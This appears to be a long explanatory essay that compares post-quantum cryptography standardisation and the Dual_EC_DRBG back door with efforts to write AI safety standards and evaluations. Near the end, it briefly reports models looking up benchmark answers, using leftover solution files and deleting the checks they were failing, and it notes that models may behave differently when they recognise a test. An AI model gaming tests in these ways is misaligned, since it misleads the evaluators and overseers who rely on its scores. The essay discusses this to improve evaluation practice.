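| Post-quantum key exchange | 2016 | August 2024 (the algorithm), August 2026 (its use in TLS) | More than half of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network by October 2025 |
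| Post-quantum certificates | 2016 | August 2024 (the algorithms) | No public certificates in use in October 2025 |

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles most internet traffic once two computers have agreed on a secret key. NIST chose it through an open competition, which a Belgian design won, as Goldberg and Voci of Cloudflare recount in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*. A later, similar competition for a hash function called SHA-3 took five years.

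TLS 1.3 went through 28 drafts. Browser makers and server companies tried some of them on live traffic and found that certain firewalls dropped connections they didn't recognise. The working group changed the opening messages to look more like TLS 1.2, and the connections went through. This added months, but a committee that had only read the drafts would probably have published a protocol that failed for some users. The 94% figure from TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) includes QUIC, a newer transport protocol with TLS 1.3 built in.

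A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of methods that computers commonly use to agree on a key and to sign certificates, though it would pose little danger to AES. Nobody has built such a machine, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, so key exchange needs replacing well before the machine exists.

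### Eighty-two designs and eight years of attacks

NIST opened its post-quantum competition to cryptographers anywhere in 2016. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), teams submitted 82 designs, and anyone could try to break them. NIST used the attacks and comments to narrow the field over three rounds, and in 2022 it chose four designs to standardise. It published three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The fourth, a signature scheme that is hard to program safely, was still unfinished in October 2025.

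The competition was open and NIST heard from everybody, but it made the decision itself rather than by consensus, so a disappointed team could not delay the result by objecting.

The attacks eliminated designs that had looked respectable. Researchers broke several signature schemes, including one called Rainbow, "with a laptop over the weekend". In 2022, six years after the call, they completely broke SIKE, a key-exchange candidate with attractively small keys. In a later NIST contest for more signature schemes, cryptographers broke many of the 40 entries within a week. That contest is still running, with nine candidates left, according to Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*.

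Some cryptographers think NIST took too long. In *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a thread on a public mailing list, Mattsson (2024) wrote that NIST should probably have picked the most promising candidates much earlier. An early choice might well have worked, but it could also have failed. In 2018 Google and Cloudflare tested two candidates on live connections. One was a sound design that closely resembled ML-KEM in size, and the other, SIKE, turned out to be worthless. At the time nobody, including these two well-informed companies, could tell which design was sound.

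Some doubt remained even after eight years. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In April 2024, four months before NIST published the standards, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for closely related problems. Experts took ten days to find the error that invalidated it. NIST has since selected HQC, a slower method that doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

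### Browsers went first

Browser makers adopted a hybrid key exchange before all this was finished. In a hybrid exchange, the browser and the server run an old method and a new one together. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (2026) set out the details in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, the IETF standard. In the most common version, an elliptic-curve method called X25519 produces a 32-byte secret and ML-KEM produces another. The browser and server join the two secrets and derive their encryption key from all 64 bytes. An attacker has to break both methods, so if ML-KEM proves weak, the connection is no less secure than before.

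| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | Chrome runs its first post-quantum experiment |
| October 2022 | Cloudflare turns on hybrid key exchange on its servers |
| March 2024 | Chrome turns it on by default on desktop computers |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes ML-KEM |
| November 2024 | Firefox follows on desktop, and Chrome on Android |
| October 2025 | Apple begins its rollout |
| February 2026 | The IESG approves the IETF text |
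| August 2026 | The IETF publishes it |

Cloudflare (2026) reported that over 65% of its human traffic used post-quantum encryption in April, four months before publication. The IETF's rules allow deployment this early. A company can register an identifier for a new key-exchange method in TLS without an IETF standard. It needs the standard only to have the method marked as recommended. By the time the IESG announced its approval in *Protocol Action* (2026), every major browser had been using the method for months.

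Old network equipment delayed Chrome's rollout of the hybrid method, which increases the browser's half of the key exchange from 32 bytes to 1,216. Some devices could not handle an opening message that didn't fit in a single packet. Cloudflare thinks Chrome could otherwise have begun the rollout five years earlier. Google contacted the makers of the faulty devices one by one, which a standards body probably wouldn't have done.

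Deploying early caused small problems. The first deployments used Kyber, the competition version of ML-KEM, and browser makers had to replace it in 2024. The name of the common hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, also lists its two parts in the wrong order, which the IETF text attributes to "historical reasons".

Servers are further behind. In September 2025, 39% of the 100,000 most popular domains supported post-quantum key exchange, up from 28% six months earlier. Among customer servers behind Cloudflare, support was 3.7%. Automated traffic also lowers the overall share of requests that use post-quantum encryption. TechnologyChecker found that this share was 57.3% of all requests to Cloudflare in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32% a year earlier.

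Vendors of IPsec products, which link company networks, also moved before they had a finished standard, but with much worse results than TLS developers, who had agreed on a single draft. Goldberg and Voci report that the IPsec vendors shipped their own post-quantum methods, which could not work with one another, and that this set the migration back by years. Early deployment seems to depend on some agreement like the shared TLS draft, even if the formal standard comes later.

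### Why certificates lag

Post-quantum signatures are far larger than the ones they replace, and a single visit to a website uses several of them. A browser opening Cloudflare's blog for the first time receives five signatures and two public keys. Replacing them all with the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA would add about 15 kilobytes. Among new connections of the type browsers use, more than half transfer only around 8 kilobytes in total. Cloudflare estimated that an extra 9 kilobytes would slow the handshake by about 15%. Google wants to keep the slowdown in Chrome to 10%.

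Site owners also gain little by adopting post-quantum certificates early. Attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later, but they can't use a quantum computer to forge a certificate until a powerful enough one exists. More organisations have to act as well. Certificate authorities need new hardware to hold their signing keys, auditors must check it, and the CA/Browser Forum must approve the algorithms.

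Some of the delay came from consensus itself. The IETF took almost a year to settle two questions about ML-DSA certificates, one of which was how to store a private key. Nearly everyone preferred a compact 32-byte format, but some vendors had already made keys that could not be converted to it, so the IETF allowed three formats. A draft for hybrid signatures offered 26 combinations of algorithms at one point and still had 18 a year later. The draft also included a shortlist to help people choose, which grew from three options to six.

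Google and Cloudflare are testing a different design, Merkle Tree Certificates, which replaces most of the signatures with a proof of less than 800 bytes. An IETF group is also working on certificates for TLS. If the design succeeds, the web will have avoided a clumsy upgrade by waiting.

### Deadlines that moved closer

In June 2025 Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher, calculated that a machine with fewer than one million qubits could break a common type of RSA key, down from an earlier estimate of about 20 million. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reports that Google moved its post-quantum migration target up to 2029 after further advances, including its own result on elliptic curves. In April 2026 Cloudflare set the same target.

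In June, the US government ordered agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Federal Register, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). The previous target was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). The order also calls for a rule that would make covered contractors comply by the end of 2030. Goldberg and Voci expect the contractor rule to matter most, because the same suppliers sell to hospitals and banks.

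NIST published its timetable for everything else in October 2026, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It deprecates the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the 2030 date applies to RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size, so using a longer key doesn't extend the deadline. Britain also aims for 2035, Australia for 2030, and the EU for 2030 or 2035 depending on the use.

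These dates look tight. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports NIST's estimate that full adoption could take 10 to 20 years, which would be between 2034 and 2044 if counted from August 2024. A congressional watchdog found in October that none of the 24 federal agencies it examined had fully carried out three basic preparatory steps. If NIST's competition had run three years longer, agencies would have had no approved algorithm until 2027, and the 2030 deadline would have been barely feasible.

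### Europe's late AI standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards to support the AI Act. The standards concern "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, not the catastrophic risks that frontier developers' safety frameworks cover. Companies were supposed to have the standards before the legal duties began.

| | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
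| Standards | August 2025 | End of 2026, with several expected only by April 2027 |
| Rules for standalone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Smith, who writes about AI standards, reported the first delay to the standards, from August 2025 into 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the two bodies' governing boards adopted an exceptional package of measures in October 2025, which included asking a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. A small group writes faster, but fewer people have a say in the text.

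The EU then changed its legal deadlines to fit the standards. The Commission proposed its "Digital Omnibus" package on 19 November 2025 (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). According to law firm Pinsent Masons, the delay in the package was meant to leave time for standards, tools and guidelines. The European Parliament and the Council formally agreed to the package (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The Commission is also drafting interim guidance in case some standards miss the new dates too (CADE, *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*).

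This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that law will give standards their force, because the European law depended on standards that did not yet exist and was delayed when they were late. A firm that would rather face the rules later also has little reason to help finish the drafts, whether or not any has acted on this. According to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind described the same gap between law and standards at a panel in February, though she said it had made standards work an urgent priority for her company.

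International standards are not much quicker. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, close to the limit in its rules. By autumn 2026, the leading developers were releasing new models within weeks of one another. Work on a three-year standard published then would have begun in autumn 2023, when the best models were chatbots that mostly answered one message at a time, and its drafters would have had to foresee agents that work alone for hours.

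Cryptographers were no faster than this, but NIST could spend eight years on its post-quantum cryptography competition because RSA stayed the same throughout and no quantum computer could yet break it. Frontier models change while standards for them are being written, and people are already using them.

### The case against standardising early

Setting standards quickly may be the wrong aim if nobody yet knows which tests work. Suppose a committee had agreed in 2023 to test whether models could help with biological weapons by asking 200 written questions that a safe model should be unable to answer. By 2026, a model could fail to answer those questions from memory but still guide a novice through the work if it had a browser and a day.

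Replacing the test would be harder than writing it, because developers would have built their procedures around it and auditors would have trained on it. If a law gave companies that followed the standard a presumption of conformity, a developer could cite its pass as proof of compliance even after researchers had discredited the test, and would have good reason to oppose a stricter one. The IETF found with private keys that even a few early adopters can entrench an inferior choice.

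The science is unsettled enough to make this a real danger. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the frameworks often leave out why a developer chose a threshold and how a test result relates to the likelihood or severity of harm. The international standards call for such reasoning, but they are abstract and are not updated as fast as AI changes. A committee could combine the two, as the paper recommends, but it could not explain how test scores relate to real harm where researchers have not established the link.

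Waiting also has a drawback, as the IPsec vendors discovered. Without a common test, each developer writes its own, and its customers and auditors get used to it.

### Fixed rules, changing tests

At the February panel, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum argued for separating the stable parts of a standard from those that change. The standard could specify the process, such as when a developer must test and what it must report, and leave the particular evaluations to an annex that experts revise as models improve.

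TLS is a good precedent for a standard that keeps pace with technology. The IETF published version 1.3 in 2018, six years before the ML-KEM algorithm became a standard, and browser makers added ML-KEM without changing the protocol. Engineers call this crypto agility, the ability to swap an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. An AI standard could likewise require developers to set up their testing so that they can replace an evaluation in weeks.

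But the registry of TLS algorithms is quick because an identifier is almost no evidence that an algorithm is secure. Browser makers relied on NIST's competition to judge security, and it took eight years. An annex of AI tests would need an equally trusted way to choose the tests. It would also need a lighter procedure for changes, since an annex that had to pass the full ISO/IEC ballots would be no quicker to update than the standard. Under European law, a company would also need to know which version of the annex earns it the presumption of conformity.

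Interim specifications can also save time. ISO and IEC already have shorter documents for subjects still under development, and the Commission's fallback guidelines would serve a similar purpose. Browser makers used Kyber as an interim method for key exchange while NIST finished ML-KEM, then dropped it within months. They could switch quickly because browsers update themselves and both ends of a connection can negotiate a different method. The private keys that vendors made too early were much harder to get rid of.

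Replacing an interim AI evaluation should be more like replacing Kyber than replacing the private keys. A developer can run a new test on its next model and stop running the old one, as long as no contract or statute names the old test, though it would lose some ability to compare new models with earlier ones. Interim documents can also become permanent if the committee loses interest once they are in place.

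Developers could also follow the browser makers and adopt a practice before anyone publishes the standard. Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm told the February panel that safety standards usually come after the products. Developers have already done this to some extent through their safety frameworks, but the frameworks use different thresholds and baselines, so they look more like the IPsec vendors' incompatible methods than the single draft behind TLS.

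The hybrid design suggests a way to try new tests safely. A developer could run an experimental evaluation alongside its existing one and hold back a model that exceeded the danger threshold on either. If the new test proved useless, the developer would still have run the old one. Running both would cost more and produce more false alarms, much as hybrid key exchange sends more data than either method alone.

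Browser makers and Cloudflare also had the advantage of being able to see their mistakes when they deployed early. When Cloudflare scanned its customers' servers, it found that the fastest way to turn on post-quantum encryption would break 0.05% of connections, so it used a slower one by default. A developer that adopts a poor safety evaluation may not find out that it is poor until somebody causes harm.

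### What the cryptographers agreed on

All of these replies rely on examples in which people knew what they were defending against. NIST assumed an attacker with both ordinary and quantum computers, and defined each level of security by comparison with a known task. A level 1 algorithm must be at least as hard to break as recovering a 128-bit AES key by trying every possibility. Designers could disagree about whether an algorithm met that standard, but they all used the same one. Frontier developers have no common standard of this kind, and measure danger against different baselines.

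Cryptographers could also publish everything. When someone broke SIKE, others could settle the matter by checking the attack. A test for dangerous biological knowledge cannot be that open, because the questions might help an attacker and developers could train their models on the answers. Yet a secret test would lack the public scrutiny that made NIST's choices credible. Misuse filters are easier to scrutinize, since outsiders can attack a filter without seeing how it works and show whether they got the forbidden answer.

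Nobody has proved that ML-KEM is secure, so confidence in it rests on years of failed attacks on one design and grows a little with each further year without a break. A frontier developer replaces its model every few months, and a failed attack on the old model is much weaker evidence about the new one. Only a test or safeguard that carries over from one model to the next could build confidence in the same way.

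## Can a standards body resist its strongest members?

Any organization that writes AI safety standards will need the developers' help, and critics fear that whoever supplies the experts will end up writing the rules. Cryptographers have long had this fear about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government secrets and breaks other people's codes. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the NSA claims to be the country's largest employer of mathematicians.

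### A back door in a published standard

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so computers make them with a random-number generator. An attacker who can predict the generator's output can work out the key without breaking the encryption. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with several generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA provided Dual_EC_DRBG, according to Kelsey (2014) in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*.

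Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, printed in the standard. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody can feasibly recover the number from the result. At each step the generator holds a secret number *r*. It uses *r* × Q to produce its random output and *r* × P to produce its next secret.

Suppose whoever chose the points secretly knows that P = 5 × Q. He can multiply the output *r* × Q by 5 to get *r* × P, which is the generator's next secret, and then predict everything it produces from then on. In practice the multiplier would be almost 80 digits long, so nobody else could find it. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but he can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

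Outsiders noticed the danger early. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the Canadian company Certicom knew about the back door by 2005. Its patent application, which included examples of how to exploit the back door, became public a month after NIST's standard. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the problem at a conference. They did not accuse anyone, because they couldn't tell whether anybody knew the secret multiplier needed to use the back door.

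NIST kept the generator in its standard for another six years. ANSI and ISO had also standardised it, so their consensus procedures didn't keep it out either. The generator was slower than the alternatives and its output was less random, which should have limited its use, but Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in the company's products. RSA denied the allegation.

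In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had subverted the standard. NIST then "strongly" advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment (Route Fifty, *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*, 2013). NIST dropped the generator from its draft recommendations in April 2014.

NIST (2014) also published a draft of its procedures for writing cryptographic standards and asked its main advisory committee to review them. Outside experts each submitted an individual report before the committee made a joint recommendation (Kelsey 2015). The committee found that NIST had ignored the warnings partly because it lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

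Open publication let independent researchers find the flaw, but nobody at NIST had both the knowledge and the authority to act on their warning. NIST's later post-quantum competition was much more open. The affair can't fully explain that openness, because NIST had already run an open competition for AES in 1997.

It also damaged NIST's position as the world's main source of cryptographic standards. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, found that the disclosure reinforced the desire of some governments and companies to write their own standards. A standards body that could lose users to a rival has some reason to resist a powerful member, though in this case the threat became real only after a leak.

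### Banks ask to keep reading their traffic

In older versions of TLS, a browser could send a secret encrypted with the server's long-term RSA key. A bank could copy that key to its monitoring equipment and decrypt recorded traffic to investigate fraud and find faults. But a thief who stole the key could also read years of recordings. TLS 1.3 removed this method and had both sides use fresh keys for each connection, then delete them.

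In September 2016 a representative of American financial firms asked the IETF's TLS working group to keep the old method. The group had already been working on TLS 1.3 for more than two years, and it refused. In 2017 supporters proposed a design in which the server would reuse one key, which a bank could still share with its own equipment. They later offered a version that required the browser's agreement. The group discussed the proposals at meetings in Prague and London but found no consensus to adopt either, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 without them in August 2018.

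Two months later ETSI, a European standards body whose members are mostly companies, published a variant with a reusable key. It called the variant eTLS, then renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected to the name. A server that uses it can connect to an ordinary TLS 1.3 browser, which can't easily detect the reused key. So the IETF's refusal couldn't stop a bank from doing this, but it kept the practice out of the standard that everybody else follows.

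Banks are a rich industry but had little influence in the TLS group, so this is not a clear case of a standards body resisting a powerful member. Browser makers and large internet companies had far more influence, and many of their engineers opposed the request. Consensus rules also favour opponents of a proposal. The banks needed broad agreement to add their method, while their opponents only had to show that it was lacking.

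### Post-quantum encryption without a backup

The IETF's latest dispute is over whether to publish a way of using ML-KEM alone. Most browsers use it in a hybrid with an older elliptic-curve method. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argues that keeping the older method adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing.

Supporters want the document because some buyers require ML-KEM alone. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, mentions purchasing rules modelled on the NSA's and reports that the bodies behind Wi-Fi and mobile network standards also asked for a stable text to refer to. Replying to Lee, Dukhovni (2026) stressed that the document only describes how to use ML-KEM alone for those who choose it.

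The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has opposed the draft from the start and suspects NSA influence. *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), on his blog at cr.yp.to, lists a post asking whether an attacker could simply buy the standardisation of weakened cryptography.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The working group's chairs declare rough consensus to adopt the draft, and Bernstein begins to appeal |
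| October 2025 | The IESG answers an appeal but asks the responsible area director to check the consensus |
| November 2025 | The area director agrees with the chairs |
| December 2025 | A first last call ends without consensus to publish |
| January 2026 | The Internet Architecture Board, which hears further appeals, answers one, and Bernstein complains to the IESG again |
| June 2026 | The board denies his most recent appeal |
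| July 2026 | After a third last call, the chairs declare rough consensus to publish |
| October 2026 | The draft has IESG approval and is waiting for publication |

The October appeal shows that the process has little independence. The IESG (2025) declined to reopen Bernstein's procedural complaints, some of which it had already answered. It accepted that one question remained, whether the chairs had judged the consensus correctly, and sent it to the area director, the level of management whose handling of the dispute he was appealing. The IETF (2025) published the director's reasoning along with a timeline. In an April complaint on cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein accused the area director of overstating support and understating opposition.

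The chairs' decision in July started another argument about counting. They said raw numbers could not establish consensus, then put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had reached that figure. One of the chairs replied that the emails were public and that the chairs would not release further analysis. Ivezic thinks the decision to publish was defensible but faults the chairs for giving a number they wouldn't explain.

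A seven-in-ten majority would pass ANSI's two-thirds test but fail an ISO/IEC ballot. At the IETF, the size of the majority should matter less than whether the group has answered the objections. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, wrote two days before the last call closed that nobody had addressed any of her objections.

All the appeals that Ivezic lists failed, but the opponents still affected the result. After the first last call, the chairs could not publish the draft as it stood. One critic later said that a revision had resolved his technical objections. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) now warns about weak random-number generators and cites research on Dual_EC_DRBG. The document will be informational, and the registry of TLS methods will list standalone ML-KEM with an "N" in its "recommended" column, which means the IETF has made no statement about whether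 it is suitable. Lange fears that readers will take publication as an endorsement anyway.

Refusing was harder for the IETF than it had been with the banks. Companies had already registered identifiers for using ML-KEM on its own and built software that used them, so without an IETF document they would have followed vendors' instructions or gone to another body. Publishing a document on this option without recommending it kept the text under public review, but also gave buyers who demand the option an official document to cite.

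In December 2026 the older half of the hybrid also came into doubt. The US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, without saying which. Soghoian reports informed speculation that elliptic curves are affected. If so, the hybrid gives less extra protection than its supporters assumed, though keeping a second method still adds little overhead. NIST says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian also understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so outside cryptographers can't check the government's judgement as they could with Dual_EC_DRBG.

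### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, thinks the largest American AI companies are trying to control their own industry's rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls their plan "a cartel by any other name". He compares it to the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) designated three firms as official raters without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. They took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

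Gomez has an interest in this, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. Hassabis's July proposal would also have exempted weaker models, so the founders would have borne the first burden, which is unusual for a cartel. But a smaller company that caught up would face tests its rivals had helped design, and until then customers might prefer a model with the official label. The history of the rating agencies suggests a fairly easy precaution, publishing the criteria for joining and for passing before anyone applies.

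Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports a similar charge from Zack Kass, who used to work at OpenAI.

Meta's objection has had more practical effect, though accounts of it differ. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, says Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) gives a milder version, citing what a White House official told Business Insider. In that account, Trump called Zuckerberg in August, and Zuckerberg didn't ask him to drop the plan but wanted appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach.

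Zuckerberg then reportedly drafted the voluntary accord that several companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg had pitched it at a state dinner, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

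If these reports are right, a powerful company resisted one set of rules and then wrote a looser set. The banks similarly got from ETSI what the IETF had refused them, but ETSI was an established body with its own procedure. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the government's alternatives in September would also have put industry in charge.

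### When rivals may agree

Competition law generally allows rivals to write technical standards together, but agreements that limit what they sell raise more concern. A common format for reporting test results carries little legal risk, while a promise by three leading developers to delay their next models carries much more because it restricts supply and could keep prices up, even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe.

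The European Commission's guidelines treat a standard as normally lawful if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and the result is available on fair terms. An invitation-only group would have trouble meeting the condition on open participation, and a binding safety pact would fail the one on voluntary compliance. Government supervision can reduce the legal risk. FINRA's rules, for example, need SEC approval. The developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such protection unless a government agreed to oversee it.

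American courts have also punished companies for abusing a standards vote. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company behind much of this effort was not immune from competition law, even though it had not broken the association's rules.

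Rivals can also use technical cooperation to keep safety low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers could similarly agree not to attempt or advertise anything stricter than a common test.

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and offer their own structure for safety talks. A narrow exemption for sharing test methods and incident reports would be easier to defend than one that also covered release dates.

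### Who gets a seat

The bodies that work on AI standards, or could do so, have quite different rules about who decides.

| Body | Who takes part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 42 | Experts nominated by national bodies | National bodies, with one vote per country |
| CEN-CENELEC | National delegations and some European interest groups | National bodies, with votes weighted by country size |
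| INCITS | Organisations with a direct interest | Committee members, under ANSI's rules on balance |
| ETSI | Mostly companies, which pay according to size | Members by consensus, or by weighted vote if that fails |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Chairs judge rough consensus |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that build frontier models | The member companies |

No voting rules for the planned Standards Authority are public.

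Giving each country one vote doesn't stop a company from influencing several countries at once. In 2007, many of Microsoft's business partners joined the Swedish committee just before it voted on whether the company's document format should become an ISO and IEC standard. Sweden's standards institute annulled the result because one company had voted more than once. ISO and IEC approved the format the following year.

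ANSI's balance rule may not prevent this kind of influence either. A cloud company that sells a developer's models or has invested in the developer might fall into a different interest category from the developer. A committee could therefore satisfy the rule even if many of its members had reason to want the same result.

Even with a fair voting rule, taking part in a standards body requires a lot of work. An expert who spends one day a week on a standard for three years would put in roughly 150 working days, in addition to any travel and fees. A frontier developer can assign several people, while a charity or small firm may struggle to spare one and will probably miss the meetings where the group settles the details. The IETF lets people join for free by email, but following the post-quantum dispute meant reading the arguments over three last calls and a series of appeals.

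The EU pays for organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses to take part in European standards work. They can comment on drafts but cannot vote at CEN-CENELEC. Their participation should put more objections on record, although the IETF's experience suggests that a recorded objection is of limited use unless someone has to answer it. Görgen says that governments in the global South are largely observing without taking part.

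### What only the developers know

Developers can reply that a committee without them would write bad tests. They have run the models and seen failures that they haven't published, and they own the computers needed for large experiments.

This is a strong argument for including developers but a much weaker one for letting them decide. NIST also relied on the organisation that knew most, and its advisers said it failed partly because it had too few experts of its own to question the advice. Brookings suggests that the G7 governments accept the AI companies' offer to help write standards but make the results enforceable.

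Shumow and Ferguson, cryptographers outside the NSA, could find the back door from a published document. AI researchers often can't check a developer's safety test that way, since they may need the model, the test questions and a lot of computing time. With that access, outsiders can find things the developer missed, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring system. A standard could require developers to provide it, but the developers on the committee would have to agree or be outvoted.

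## Can outsiders tell whether a developer complies?

When Helme surveyed TLS versions in June 2026, he needed only a program that connected to each website and recorded which version the server selected. He didn't have to ask permission, and anyone can repeat the check. Two researchers who agree on what to count will nearly always get the same answer for the same server.

Outsiders can't check a safety evaluation this easily. They need access to the model, and they have to work to draw out its abilities and judge what the results mean. If a standard required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, an outsider might have to redo much of the work to find out whether a developer had tested properly.

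### How two tests of one model can disagree

Two honest and competent evaluators could test the same model's ability to find security flaws in software and report scores of 20% and 67%.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers most of the ways such a gap can arise.

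The evaluators may not have tested exactly the same model. A company that hosts a model can run it at lower numerical precision to save computing power, or limit how much text it can take in, and either change can make the model less capable. One evaluator may also have used a version without safeguards while the other used the public version, whose refusals can look like a lack of ability. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record who hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on, and to compare early results with the developer's published scores. That comparison can catch a faulty copy of the model, but it depends on the developer's scores being right.

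The tools may differ too. A model that can run code and search the web will usually find more flaws than one that can only write answers, but it may also cheat. NAAIMES mentions models that looked up a benchmark's answers online, found solution files left in the test environment, or deleted the checks they were failing. OpenAI's list of what outside evaluators should disclose includes the model's tools and the "harness", the company's term for the software that runs the test around the model.

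Scores also depend on how much effort the evaluator puts in. Rewording the instructions or giving the model longer to reason can raise its score considerably, so a hasty evaluator will underestimate the model. An evaluator can also overestimate the model by tuning the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score. To avoid this, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that leaves about 25 for the final test. A model that would get half of all such questions right could easily get 40% on one set of 25 and 60% on another by chance. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more.

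A difference in scoring alone could explain the gap between 20% and 67%. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any attempt, and both evaluators give it five attempts at each task.

| A task counts as solved if | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The average of the five attempts counts towards the score | 20% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 67% |
| At least three attempts succeed | 6% |

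Each of these rules is valid. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the 67% better indicates the danger, while a customer who wants reliable help would care more about the 6%. Many tests also use another AI model to grade written answers, and NAAIMES wants evaluators to compare a sample of that model's grades with human ones.

Finally, the model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Models sometimes write this in their reasoning, but NAAIMES warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet know how to measure that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Better records would not solve this, because two evaluators could use identical settings, get identical scores, and both be wrong about how the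 model behaves in ordinary use.

### Repeating the test

Most of the other differences disappear if the evaluators record what they did. NAAIMES asks them to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the host, the exact test code and every setting. They should also number each version of the test. A second evaluator with the same model, questions and records ought to get a similar score. It probably won't be identical, because a model's answers vary a little even with deliberate randomness turned off, so NAAIMES also asks for a margin of error.

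These record-keeping rules would suit a formal standard well because they can stay the same while the tests change. But NAAIMES leaves out several kinds of evaluation that developers' safety frameworks rely on: tests of agents that carry out long tasks, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and measurements of how often a model misbehaves. For example, the guidance would not cover Anthropic's trial of how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biology. NAAIMES also doesn't cover how to interpret results, the step at which a developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold.

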